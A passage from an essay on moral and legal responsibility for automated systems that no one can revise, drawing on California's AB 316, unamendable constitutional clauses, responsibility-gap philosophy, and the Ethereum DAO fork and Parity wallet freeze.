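California's AB 316 is much narrower. When someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed them, the defendant may not argue in defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts. A letter from the University of San Diego (2025) supporting the bill argued that injured people would have no recourse if courts accepted that defence.

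AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable, so the plaintiff still needs a ground for suing, such as California's general duty to take ordinary care, which the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis lists as existing law. The text on GovBuddy's *AB 316* page also preserves the defendant's other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and how far other people were at fault.

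The relief fund's program probably falls outside AB 316, because it only compares a gauge reading with four metres, and the law's definition of artificial intelligence requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output. A model with published weights is a better test. Suppose a developer publishes a model, later discovers that it gives dangerous medical advice, and can't correct the copies that other people have downloaded. One of those copies then advises a patient to take a harmful dose, and she sues the developer.

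AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the model acted on its own, but it doesn't mention the argument that the developer could no longer change the model. The patient's lawyer might call this the forbidden defence in other words, since a machine that no one can correct is in one sense acting on its own. The developer's lawyer would call it evidence about causation, which the law allows. The developer's reading is more natural, because the provision stops defendants from blaming the machine, and describing the limits of their own power is a different matter.

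Even on that reading, the developer might lose. The patient could argue that the developer was careless to publish the weights without more testing, knowing it could never recall them. A court would then have to decide what the developer should have foreseen before it gave up control, as philosophers do when they trace a harm to an earlier choice.

### What each use of responsibility needs

People hold one another responsible for several purposes, and only some of them require anyone to have power now. Gogoshin groups the purposes that philosophers have proposed under two headings: encouraging responsible behaviour, which reduces harm, and fulfilling the duties that a wrong leaves behind, such as apology and reparation. A finer division shows more clearly what the valley has lost:

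| Purpose | What it needs | What remains in the relief fund |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Someone who had control and knew enough when she acted | Blame for destroying the key, if that was wrong, but none for the director |
| Explanation | A record of the decision and someone who can give reasons for the rule | All of it while the founders are alive, and afterwards only the record and any reasons they wrote down |
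| Compensation | Money, and a rule about who pays | All of it, if the money comes from outside the program |
| Deterrence | Someone who still has a choice and expects to bear the cost | None for this fund, but some for people planning another |
| Repair of the fault | Revision power | None |
| Prevention of the next harm | Revision power, or power over the circumstances | A little, such as warning families and clearing the channel |

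An explanation can lose much of its value when the people who could give reasons are gone. In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct how an organisation reached a decision, from accountability, which requires a person who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. He argues that organisations are getting better at auditability and worse at accountability. Once the relief fund's last founder has died, nobody will be left to answer for the fund, even though it will be fully auditable.

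Compensation depends least on control, since it doesn't matter to a family whether its $2,000 comes from the program or from somewhere else. But payment can continue while the harm repeats. Suppose the tributary floods once every ten years on average, and a statute makes the charity pay the three hundred families whom the program refuses each time. Each flood costs the charity $600,000, or $60,000 a year. If a second gauge cost $30,000, the charity would install one at once if it still had the key, but without the key it has to pay after every flood.

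If the founders had expected this bill before the launch, they would have had a reason to compare the $60,000 a year for wrongful refusals with the risk of theft. A 0.6% yearly chance of losing the whole ten million dollars also costs $60,000 a year on average. So if they could have shared the key among trustees and kept the yearly risk of theft below 0.6%, keeping the key would have been cheaper than destroying it. Strict liability would have given them a reason to make this comparison without anyone having to prove that destroying the key was careless.

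Deterrence works only if the founders expect that they can be made to pay. A charity can spend its money or close, and a developer who publishes a program under a false name may be impossible to find. A law that relies on deterrence would therefore have to require a deposit or proof of insurance before the launch, while someone can still refuse to go ahead.

Blame may not be the best way to prevent harm even where people do have control. Gogoshin retells Waller's account of Toyota, which once punished workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so they hid small problems until they became large ones. Toyota then began treating mistakes as faults in the process and valuing the workers who reported them, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

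In both examples, a report helps only if someone can act on it. A Toyota worker who pointed out a badly fitting door helped because someone could then change how the factory fitted doors. In the valley, nobody has any reason to hide a wrongful refusal, but reporting one changes nothing.

### Scapegoats and moral crumple zones

If a society can hold people responsible for systems they do not control, it may choose whoever is easiest to reach. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

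One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of relying on automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar danger when manufacturers respond to accidents by claiming the user misused the system, and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

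According to an article on AIhub, Elish's idea leaves out that, before any failure, the same workers quietly correct many of the system's mistakes, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. That can't happen with the relief fund, because no one can correct its decisions. The director can therefore be blamed for the program without having any chance to prevent that blame.

She is nevertheless the obvious scapegoat, because she has an office in the valley, her name is on the charity's letters, and the founders may have moved away. If a court made her pay for the refusals out of her own savings, it would punish her for taking the job. Probably nobody sensible would take it after her, and the families would lose the one person who still warns them and raises money for them.

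The objection has less force against the founders, who once had control. Its force also depends on what a society assigns. A duty to explain would take some of the director's time and cause her some embarrassment, while a duty to pay could ruin her. Her consent would make either duty fairer but would not remove the problem entirely. A company could hire someone with little money and few prospects to accept responsibility for its system, and then point to that person's signature whenever something went wrong.

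Defenders of assigned responsibility can reply that payment need not involve blame. Since 1974, New Zealand has run a public scheme that pays for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return people generally can't sue for damages over those injuries. The valley could have a similar fund for families whom the program wrongly refuses. The fund could pay them without blaming anyone, even if every founder had died.

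A scheme that assigns no blame may also fail to deter people from building systems that no one can correct. If every designer of an automated fund paid the same levy, those who kept a key for changing the program would pay as much as those who destroyed theirs. An insurer could instead charge more for a system that no one can correct. A factory's insurer can also insist on sprinklers after a small fire or raise the premium the next year, but the relief fund's insurer would have no such influence over the program, which would keep running even if the charity stopped paying its premiums.

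The safest arrangement would be for the founders to provide all the money before the launch. Producing $60,000 a year at 3% interest takes $2 million, so they would have had to set aside a fifth as much as they put into the relief fund. Someone would also have to decide which families the program had wrongly refused. That person could take bribes or favour the mayor's supporters, the kind of abuse the founders destroyed the key to prevent.

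## The case for systems that nobody can change

Any arrangement that lets people correct the relief fund's program also gives somebody a chance to corrupt it, and destroying the key ended that danger for good. Some writers have argued, about cars, contracts and constitutions, that people are occasionally better off when no one can interfere with a system. A few also argue that a responsibility gap can be good in itself.

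### Moor on overrides and basic values

Moor considered three rules for limiting what computers may decide, and rejected them all. The first would keep computers from making any decision that people want to make themselves. But if a computer could save many more lives by taking over some medical decisions, doctors' wish to make them would hardly be a good enough reason to refuse. The second would reserve for people the decisions they make more competently than computers. Moor replied that some work, such as long space flights, is so dull or dangerous that slightly worse decisions might be acceptable if they spared people from it. The third rule, that computers should never make decisions people can't override, seemed to him the most reasonable, but he rejected it because of the example of computer-driven cars.

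The argument depends on comparing results. Suppose that human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in some country, and that computer-driven cars would kill 10,000 if passengers could take over and 4,000 if they could not. The override then leads to 6,000 more deaths a year, and it is hard to see what benefit to passengers could justify them. On this view, which Moor called instrumental, whether to let a computer decide depends on how well that serves people's goals and values in the particular situation.

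His one limit was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them come first. His examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge all other decisions by these goals, and have no further goals by which to judge the goals themselves. A computer that could change them might put the welfare of computers above that of people, and it would then be doing well by its new standards.

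Read literally, this limit doesn't exclude the relief fund's program, because the founders chose its goals. But they also permanently ranked two goals that can conflict: keeping the money safe and getting it to everyone who has been flooded. After the dam failure, most people in the valley would rank them differently, but they can't change the ranking. Moor thought his limit would rule out very little because people rarely change their basic goals. They change their priorities more often.

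The car example concerns overrides and doesn't show that anyone should give up the power to revise. Suppose a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular, the cars' program fails to recognise it, and 500 riders die each year. The evidence against overrides came from passengers who grabbed the wheel, so it is no reason to stop engineers from spending months on a correction and testing it before they install it.

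A defender could extend the argument by supposing that revisions also make the roads more dangerous, perhaps because carmakers lobby for higher speeds. On Moor's view, that would be a reason to give up the power to revise the program too. But he wanted people to settle such questions by evidence, and there is much less evidence about revisions than about overrides. Passengers might override their cars thousands of times a year, which lets statisticians compare the results, while a ministry might revise the program only five times in a decade. Once the ministry has given up that power, nobody can learn whether another revision would have helped.

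Moor gave people a continuing responsibility to review a computer, but that review serves little purpose once nobody can override or revise the computer. The findings can only help people protect themselves from the program or design a better one elsewhere. Moor also warned that economic incentives could stop people from investigating, and few organisations will pay for a review that can't change anything. His position therefore fits cars that passengers can't override much better than it fits cars that nobody can revise. Kuflik drew roughly the same distinction.

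### Tying people to the mast

A better argument for giving up the power to revise is that it makes commitments credible. A king who can cancel his own debts will find it hard to borrow, because lenders know he can. If he could make his promise to repay impossible to break, he would get better terms, so having less power would leave him better off. Similarly, if no one can change a rule, there is nobody worth bribing or threatening, and a later majority can't vote the rule away. This even protects the director of the relief fund. The mayor has no reason to pressure her if she can truthfully tell him she can't help his supporters.

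Companies have a similar reason to want contracts that execute automatically. Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, mainly criticizes such contracts but grants that they save money on monitoring and lawsuits because neither side can go back on the deal. The blockchain writer Elaine Ou suggests in *Contracts, Code, and Complexity* that a commitment might govern itself without the threat of litigation.

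The usual comparison is with Ulysses. In Homer's story, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* argues that the parties to a smart contract must bind themselves in the same way. It adds that the state may want to stop them if the terms are grossly unfair.

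The story of Ulysses gives the founders of the relief fund less support than they need, because they bound other people, for decades, and left nobody with the power to release them. Ulysses bound himself, for a short time, against a danger he could name. His crew could untie him whenever they chose, and they did so once the ship had passed the Sirens.

*Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell's dissertation on constitutional commitment, questions how much the first of these differences matters. It argues that both supporters and critics have wrongly assumed that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If so, the valley could be committed to a rule it never chose, though this would not make the rule fair.

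How long a program has to run matters more. Suppose the charity also holds a raffle, and a program draws the winning ticket on Saturday and then stops. The organisers may be tempted to cheat, and the program needs only the ticket numbers and finishes within a week, so few people would want anyone to be able to change it. The relief fund creates the same temptation, but its program depends on a river and has to work for decades.

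### Constitutional clauses that no one may amend

Many countries have tried to make some of their constitutional rules permanent. A French amendment of 1884 barred later amendments from changing the republican form of government. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, Roznai (2017) found clauses of this kind in 17% of constitutions adopted from 1789 to 1944, 27% from 1945 to 1988, and 53% from 1989 to 2013. In some countries, including Brazil and Turkey, courts may strike down an amendment that violates such a clause, even if the legislature followed the correct procedure.

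These clauses work only if people enforce them. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, asks what in politics could bind leaders as the ropes bound Ulysses, and why a popular president would respect limits that get in the way. Such limits failed in El Salvador, where the constitution restricted presidential re-election and prohibited amending the rules on it. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, describes how the legislature removed all the judges of the constitutional chamber in May 2021 and appointed new ones the same day. Four months later, the new judges ruled that the president could serve consecutive terms. On 31 July 2025, with the ban on amending the re-election rules still in force, the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election, in a process that took less than four hours.

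This example strongly supports the case for immutable contracts, since a program on a blockchain has no judges to replace. But a permanent rule can also protect an injustice. In 1861 the US Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery four years later. Portugal's constitution of 1976 made collective ownership of the means of production an unamendable principle. In 1989 the legislature removed that principle by amending the list of unamendable principles.

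Roznai objects to the Portuguese method because it evades the purpose of the clause. He also thinks a later amendment could have repealed the Corwin Amendment, because the power to amend a constitution can't be used to limit itself permanently. A rule that enforced itself would have blocked both Portugal's change and El Salvador's. Someone who welcomes the first and deplores the second is judging by the content of the rule or by how the change came about.

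The best-known objection to unamendable clauses is that they let the "dead hand" of the past rule the living. In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai discusses this objection and the worry that people with no lawful way to change a rule may turn to revolution. He replies by distinguishing the power to amend a constitution, which the people have delegated to bodies such as legislatures, from the people's own power to make a new one. An unamendable clause limits only the power to amend. It works like an instruction to a trustee, reserving the decision for the people the trustee acts for.

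This answers much of the objection to constitutional clauses, but it can't be used to defend the relief fund, whose rule the valley's residents can't replace even if they all agree. Even for constitutions, ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* advises drafters not to adopt such clauses lightly, because a united parliament with strong public support might later be unable to change them.

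Some of the benefits of commitment don't require permanence. Roznai points out that even a clause politicians can eventually remove makes them debate the change in public, adds a step to the procedure, and may make them hesitate. A rule can also be fixed for a limited period. He reports that the French constitution of 1791 barred amendments for ten years, though a revolution overthrew it the following summer.

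### Whether a responsibility gap can be a good thing

Defenders of automation usually treat a responsibility gap as a drawback and argue that automation's benefits outweigh it. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* that the gap can also be a benefit. In their main case, "Decision-Procedure Designer", a government passes a law giving money to people of modest means. It must decide whether to have officials process the applications or to use an AI system that decides alone. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, but nobody would be fully responsible for the system's mistakes. The natural choice is to use officials, so that somebody is responsible when an applicant doesn't get the money she is owed.

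But when an official is to blame for a refusal, two bad things have happened: the applicant has lost her money, and the official has done wrong. Mainz and colleagues follow the philosopher Victor Tadros in holding that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, partly because it leads to blame, punishment and guilt, but also in itself. If your daughter Anna and another person, Dora, were in hospital after a fight in which one attacked and the other only defended herself, you would hope that Anna was not the attacker. You would still hope so if both had died and nobody else could ever find out. Letting a machine decide spares officials any wrongs they would otherwise do.

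Danaher had welcomed some responsibility gaps because they relieve people of the psychological burden of tragic choices. Mainz and colleagues' argument requires neither a tragic choice nor a burden. They imagine two racists who screen job applications and turn down black applicants, one with pleasure and the other out of habit. Neither feels any burden, but on this view both their lives would go better if a machine did the screening.

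One objection is that automation also takes away the credit for good decisions. Mainz and colleagues answer it with some arithmetic. Let a right decision be worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10. If officials decide correctly only four times in ten, the average value of a decision is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2

If each right decision that someone is responsible for counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the machine scores zero, because no one is responsible for what it decides. It therefore scores better than officials only when they are wrong more often than they are right. Officials who are right nine times in ten would score +8 over ten decisions.

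Their other reply is that avoiding wrong matters more than doing right. One person assesses two job applications correctly, while another assesses three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. Both score +20, but most people would rather be the first. This reply is more convincing, though it doesn't settle how much more a wrong decision should count than a right one.

Mainz and colleagues claim only to have found one reason in favour of gaps, which other reasons may outweigh. It is a weak reason for making a system impossible to revise. Their comparison assumes equal accuracy, which is unlikely to last. Officials who had refused three hundred flooded families would soon learn about the tributary, but the program can't. In their case, the government could also go back to using officials. Removing that option would mean that people like the director no longer did wrong by leaving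 the program uncorrected, but flooded families would lose $600,000 each time the program refused their claims. If destroying the key was wrong, the founders did wrong instead of her.

### The DAO and the agreement outside the code

Another defence of immutable contracts relies on consent. If people agree to be governed by a program, perhaps they have no grounds for complaint about anything it does. When someone used a bug to take more than $50 million from The DAO in 2016, some purists argued that this person had done nothing wrong, because the code allowed it. The investors had accepted terms which, according to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*, provided that if anything conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls".

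The law professor Adam Kolber makes two claims against this view in *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility* (2018). The first is that the code does not contain the parties' whole agreement. The slogan "the code is the contract" therefore can't settle whether anyone should have undone the loss, and Kolber takes no position on that question. The terms partly support him, because the sentence that gave the code its authority was in English. A purist could answer that the sentence merely directs readers to the code. That answer doesn't work against the families below the dam, who never agreed to any terms.

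Kolber's second claim is that the slogan increases what he calls "artificial responsibility". *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility* defines this as the ability of machines to control important matters when people have little opportunity to veto decisions or take back control. The term refers to power that people have handed over, so a machine can have a lot of artificial responsibility without being accountable for anything.

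Kolber thinks this worries people more directly than machine intelligence does. A brilliant machine that controls nothing is not especially dangerous, unless it can manipulate people into acting for it. Bitcoin has almost no intelligence, but it moves billions of dollars with no person, bank or government in charge. He imagines future hotels that lock out their guests and cars that drive off bridges. The slogan adds to the danger because people who believe it may refuse on principle to intervene when they could.

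A defender of these systems can reply that a commitment is supposed to make intervention difficult. That is fair for the raffle, where the worst a faulty program can do is pick the wrong winner, but much less persuasive for a car on a bridge.

Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, doubt that smart contracts, which execute automatically, can do without the courts for long. They argue that contract law exists mainly to settle complaints after something has gone wrong. A smart contract can't be broken, but one party may have signed under threat, or the program may produce a result that neither side intended. They expect the parties or the state to bring back some kind of adjudication. They also think governments may have to regulate smart contracts to prevent serious harm, so people who adopt them to escape the law could end up subject to more law.

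### What inflexible contracts cost

Inflexibility is expensive even when everyone is honest. Sklaroff gives the example of a supplier that sends a customer poor goods and wants to make up for it by allowing 60 extra days for payment. Under an ordinary contract, the two can agree to this by talking, but under a smart contract they would have to write a new contract unless they had included this concession at the start. Negotiating in advance every concession that either side might want to make would cost far more than a conversation.

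Ordinary contracts can also use vague terms on purpose. A company that hires a sales agent can require "commercially reasonable efforts" without listing everything the agent must do, and a court can decide later what was reasonable. A program needs an exact condition from the start. The founders of the relief fund could not have listed every way a house might flood, but the wording "any household that the river or its tributaries have flooded" would have covered the dam failure even though nobody foresaw it. The founders preferred a gauge because somebody would have had to judge each claim under that wording.

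Even companies that promote blockchains have relied on vague terms. R3 agreed to help Ripple and to negotiate in good faith over a longer partnership. In return, R3 got an option to buy five billion of Ripple's digital tokens at $0.0085 each. By September 2017 the price had risen to $0.20, the option was worth roughly $1 billion, and the companies were suing each other. A smart contract would have let R3 buy the tokens immediately. But no one can turn "good faith" into code, and Sklaroff thinks Ripple would have been unlikely to accept an automatic contract without an exact list of everything R3 had to do.

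Electronic data interchange, an older technology that lets companies' computers exchange orders and invoices, had raised similar hopes. It was supposed to replace paper contracts and much of the negotiation behind them. Sklaroff argues that it was useful because it did not replace them. It sped up the routine work, while managers who knew each other still settled the disputes.

These criticisms apply mainly to open networks such as Ethereum, which anyone can join. A bank that runs a private blockchain can reverse a transaction or change the rules. Its customers keep more of the flexibility of an ordinary contract, but they have to trust the bank.

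## Whether there is ever truly no one who can change the system

The relief fund's program runs on computers with many unrelated owners. None of them can alter it alone, but perhaps they could do it together. If so, the arguments about responsibility have so far relied on a false assumption. They assume that nobody can change an immutable contract on an open network such as Ethereum because such a network, unlike a bank's private blockchain, has nobody in charge. Ethereum's users have twice had to decide whether to make a collective change like this when a large sum was at stake. They acted for the investors in The DAO in 2016, but not for the owners of the Parity wallets, whose money has been stuck since 2017.

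### How Ethereum's users undid the theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that used programs instead of managers, and according to Kolber it quickly raised $160 million. On 17 June 2016 someone began draining it. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, explained the method the same day (Buterin, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, 2016). Members could withdraw their share through a function named "split". The thief's program called that function again while the first call was still running, so The DAO paid out many times. The money went to an offshoot of The DAO, whose rules stopped the thief from withdrawing it for about 27 days.

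As Fortune (2016) reported, no authority could simply return the money. A group of volunteer hackers tried to steal it back, with partial success.

Ethereum's users could still change the system by acting together, though none of them could do so alone. At the time, computers called miners grouped new transactions into blocks and added them to the shared record, while other computers, called nodes, checked the blocks. A *fork* changes a blockchain's shared rules or records, but only for those who adopt it. Buterin first proposed a fork that would invalidate any transaction taking money out of The DAO or its offshoots. This would have frozen the money without returning it to anyone. The developers dropped the idea after researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network.

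The second proposal, set out in *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), was to transfer all the ether held by The DAO and its offshoots to a refund program. Every updated computer would make the transfer at block 1,920,000, and the program would then pay one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Wilcke wrote that this was not a decision for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports the network, "or any other single entity". Owners of ether could vote, and the result would settle whether Geth, the most popular software for running a node, adopted the fork by default.

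Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that 87% favoured the fork at the last count, measured as a share of the ether people voted with, not of all ether. Some miners voted separately. In *DAO hard-fork voting on ethpool & ethermine*, dr_pra, the operator of two mining pools, promised to follow whichever side had more computing power behind it, however few miners took part.

The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners had followed it. A minority kept using the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Buterin (2016) pointed out in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on each chain.

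Supporters of the fork argued that The DAO's code had not done what its developers intended. *DAO Wars*, by the Ethereum developer Szilágyi (2016), reports that some people doubted there was anything to fix. The dissenters' declaration of independence, which Ethereum Classic still publishes, promised a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". To them, the majority resembled the burglar who finds a flaw in the relief fund's program, because it could change the record but had no right to. The majority could reply that it had forced nobody, since the dissenters kept their chain and their coins.

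It is not obvious whether the users had overridden The DAO or revised it, because the fork did some of both. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the official record of the fork, notes that it changed who held what but none of the rules for running programs. The DAO's code stayed at its address. For the stolen money, the fork was an override. But it also took the ether that the thief had never touched and put it under a different rule. This left The DAO with nothing to invest, which amounted to a revision.

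### Why the Parity wallets stayed frozen

Parity Technologies, a company that wrote software for Ethereum, offered a free wallet that released money only when several people had signed. On 19 July 2017 thieves used a bug in the wallet to take more than $30 million, and Parity published a new version the next day. The law firm Proskauer (2017) explains that each wallet in the new version was a small program that depended on one shared program, the library, for its main functions, including payments. Parity never ran the function that gave the library an owner, so anyone else could run it and become the owner.

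A programmer called 3esmit pointed this out in August. According to International Business Times' *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*, Parity regarded the suggested change as "a convenience enhancement". In November a user called devops199 became the library's owner and deleted it. "I accidentally killed it", the user wrote in a report titled *anyone can kill your contract*. Sophos quotes Parity's count of 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, then worth about $162 million. The wallets had no function for choosing another library, so their owners could not move any money even though they still had their keys.

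Only a fork could bring the library back. In December Parity suggested four ways of letting people put new code at the address of a deleted program. Hacking Distributed's *Parity Proposals' Potential Problems* (2017) warned of security risks, because people who had relied on a program being gone might find it running again. In February 2018 *EIP-867* (Phifer, Levy and Youngblom, 2018) proposed a standard format for all requests to recover lost money. (An EIP, or Ethereum Improvement Proposal, is a formal suggestion that anyone may write.) That April *Restore Contract Code* (Schoedon, 2018), written by a Parity developer and numbered EIP-999, proposed a single exception that would put a corrected library at the old address.

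The case for EIP-999 was that it would let people use ether they already owned, without moving or creating any, whereas the 2016 fork had taken ether away from someone. The owners had not written the library and could not have saved it.

Opponents asked who would decide which losses deserved a fork. They argued that reversing mistakes case by case would give people with a lot of money at stake a reason to bribe whoever made the choice. One wrote that anyone who lost a single ether should have the same chance of getting it back. Others thought Parity had been careless and that a rescue would reward it. In the forum thread *EIP-999*, one participant noticed that critics of the proposed standard format had said recoveries should be rare exceptions, while critics of the proposed exception said everyone should be able to recover lost funds.

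Bitcoin Magazine's *The Evolving Debate Over EIP-999* reports an informal vote of 330 against, 300 in favour and 9 indifferent, which some people called a fraud. Parity then announced that it did not intend to split the chain. In July 2018 Schoedon asked for EIP-999 to be marked "accepted", and opponents filed a rival request for "rejected" (Cryptonewz, 2018). In March 2019, Parity's Jutta Steiner told Fortune (2019) that a recent upgrade had strengthened the case for releasing the funds, but that releasing them would still require another fork.

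Eight years after the deletion, supporters of the owners published *EIP-XXXX*, which would restore any library that met six conditions, including that a stranger had destroyed it through a security flaw. Under the main version of the plan, recovery would go ahead only if the owners of at least half the frozen ether consented and the owners of less than a tenth objected. *EIP-XXXX* argues that a planned clean-up of inactive data may soon make recovery impossible, and it asks the community to make a deliberate decision for or against recovery before then. One commenter predicted that developers would ignore the proposal because it would set a precedent.

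The difference between the two outcomes had little to do with technical power. The sums were similar in dollars, but the Parity wallets held only about 4% as much ether as the 2016 fork had moved, which meant far fewer Ethereum users had something to lose. The 2016 decision also had a deadline, because a thief was waiting to collect the ether. The Parity ether could not be moved, so waiting another month caused no new losses.

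### Why a program depends on the people who run it

Nobody could alter The DAO's code, but a group reversed what it had done, so its decisions were a divided case. Those of the Parity wallets are too, although nobody has used the power over them. The relief fund is also a divided case if it runs on a network of this kind. The people in the valley could not add a second gauge even if they all agreed to, but the network's operators could, though most of them have never heard of the valley. The fund is a strict case only if one counts only the people it was built for.

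Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, explains why this is true of blockchain programs in general. The text of a program can't determine by itself what the program does. Something outside the text, such as a manual or another program that runs it, has to determine what each symbol means, and it has authority only because programmers and users accept it. For example, the expression 3/2 gives 1 in version 2.7 of the programming language Python but 1.5 in version 3.7, because people chose to change what the slash does.

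On a blockchain, the users must also keep agreeing on a single record. A miner who ignores what the others accept may earn nothing, so the pressure to stay together is strong. The same pressure can lead everyone to adopt a new agreement at once. Grimmelmann writes that ordinary languages drift, whereas blockchains have "occasional earthquakes". The DAO's terms, for example, referred to a program on "the Ethereum blockchain", a phrase that had one meaning when investors accepted the terms but could have either of two meanings after the fork.

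Grimmelmann describes the two chains as having different semantics, but according to Detrio's record, each instruction still did the same thing on both. The users changed the list of who owned what. Grimmelmann's main point still holds, because that list also depends on agreement.

A harder objection is that groups have this kind of power almost everywhere. English speakers could all start using "chicken" to mean beef, but no one would conclude that they control every poultry contract. A group has the kind of power that matters for responsibility only if its members have a realistic way to act together. Ethereum's users have one, because they regularly change the network's rules by updating their software before an agreed time. In September 2026, the Ethereum Foundation was publicly testing the next such change. Smaller networks also still use forks to recover money. According to New Week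 in Ethereum (2025), a fork of Gnosis Chain on 22 December 2025 recovered about $9.4 million that had been frozen after a theft.

Other possibilities are too remote to count. Readers of *EIP-XXXX* discussed a way to restore the Parity library without anyone's permission, by finding an input that would give a new program the library's old address. The search would take about 2<sup>160</sup> attempts. A million processors, each making a billion attempts a second, would need more than 10<sup>25</sup> years, so the owners could not realistically release their money this way.

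There are systems that truly no one can change. A space probe whose radio receiver has failed is probably a better example than any system on a blockchain, because it will keep following its last instructions even if everyone on Earth agrees to change them.

### Whether a crowd can be responsible for doing nothing

If the power to revise a system exists but is spread among many people, perhaps they are responsible for failing to combine it. However, most of them don't know each other, and they belong to no organisation that anyone could blame.

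The philosopher Virginia Held asked in 1970 whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In one of her examples, subway passengers watch one passenger attack another. Held thought they could be responsible for doing nothing, because together they could easily stop him and any reasonable person could see that they should. In another example, three passers-by must work together to free a man trapped under a collapsed building, but they disagree about how to do it, and he dies. Held did not hold them responsible for failing to use the right method, because it was not obvious. But they plainly needed some way to decide, and she thought they could be responsible for not finding one.

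Stephanie Collins objected in 2013 that a crowd can't have duties, because it has no way of making decisions. But each of its members may have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Suppose one passer-by proposes a method and the other two ignore her. Collins's view is fairer to her, because it implies that she has done her part and the others have not, whereas Held would first hold all three responsible together.

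Both Ethereum cases resemble the collapsed building more than the subway, because reasonable people disagreed about what to do. On Held's view, the users owed the victims a way of deciding rather than a particular decision, and they can hardly be accused of failing to organise one. In 2016 they improvised one in less than five weeks. By the time of the Parity freeze they had a much more developed one, including proposal editors, regular developer meetings, and forums.

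They did fail to finish. The editor who accepted Schoedon's proposal as a draft wrote that a fork's acceptance was "up to the userbase", but no rule determines when the userbase has refused. Held's argument would therefore support something close to the demand for a deliberate yes or no. A critic could answer that eight years without a fork is a clear enough no, but the owners still can't tell whether people considered their case and rejected it or stopped reading.

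Each person's duty depends on how much she can do. A woman who runs a single node can't restore 587 wallets, but she can say publicly that she will adopt the change if most others do. That takes a minute, and on Collins's view she may owe little more. Judging the case properly takes longer. If ten people a week asked for a fork, spending an hour on each request would take her 520 hours a year. Nobody owes strangers that much, so her duty to each victim shrinks as the number of victims grows. A standard procedure such as EIP-867 would spread the work, though some developers feared that it would bring them thousands of worthless requests.

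People who owned a lot of ether had more votes in 2016, and pool operators could commit other people's computing power, so both groups had less excuse for staying silent. The developers had the most influence. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, argued that if they released software with the fork already in it, they could hardly deny having had the final say (Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*). This slightly overstates their power, because users could reject the fork and some did. But people who don't bother to change a default end up accepting it, and few others could have written a working fork in time, so the developers could probably have prevented a rescue even though they could not guarantee one.

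This gives the relief fund little hope. The three hundred families would be asking for $600,000 on a network whose users have left $162 million frozen. A validator who has never heard of the valley has done nothing wrong. But once she has read about the families and knows that a fork could pay them, she can no longer say that nobody has the power to change the system. She can still say that her own power is too small to matter unless thousands of others join her, and that there may be good reasons not to fork.

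### Powers outside the network

People who don't help run a blockchain may also be able to change what its programs achieve. Legislatures could try, but they have trouble controlling a program directly. A government could forbid validators in its territory to process the program's transactions. But according to DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade*, a transaction will eventually get through if one validator anywhere is willing to process it. The ban would work only if most validators also refused to build on blocks containing those transactions. Making the program pay different people would be even harder, because most of the network would have to adopt a fork.

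Courts face the same limit, since no judgment against Parity could restore the library. It isn't always easy for them to make someone else pay for the loss, either. Proskauer considered whether the owners of the frozen wallets could sue Parity. The owners had accepted a licence that disclaimed almost all liability, and courts might find that a company owes no duty of care to people who use its free software. Even a successful claim might have been worth little, since Parity might not have had enough money or insurance to pay it.

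Companies that control what a program depends on may have much more power than either. Suppose the relief fund holds its ten million dollars in tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars. Issuers of such tokens can commonly freeze them at any address. The company could freeze the fund's tokens and issue the same number to a new program with two gauges. It may have no right to do this, but a court, which could not do it alone, might have the authority to order it. Together they would have revision power over the fund, even though its founders believed they had eliminated that power.

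Such a company also has a large influence on any fork, because it decides which chain's tokens it will honour. Before Ethereum switched to validators in 2022, Circle, which issues one of the largest dollar tokens, announced that it would support its token on only one chain if the network split. If the relief fund held ether instead, no company could freeze its money.

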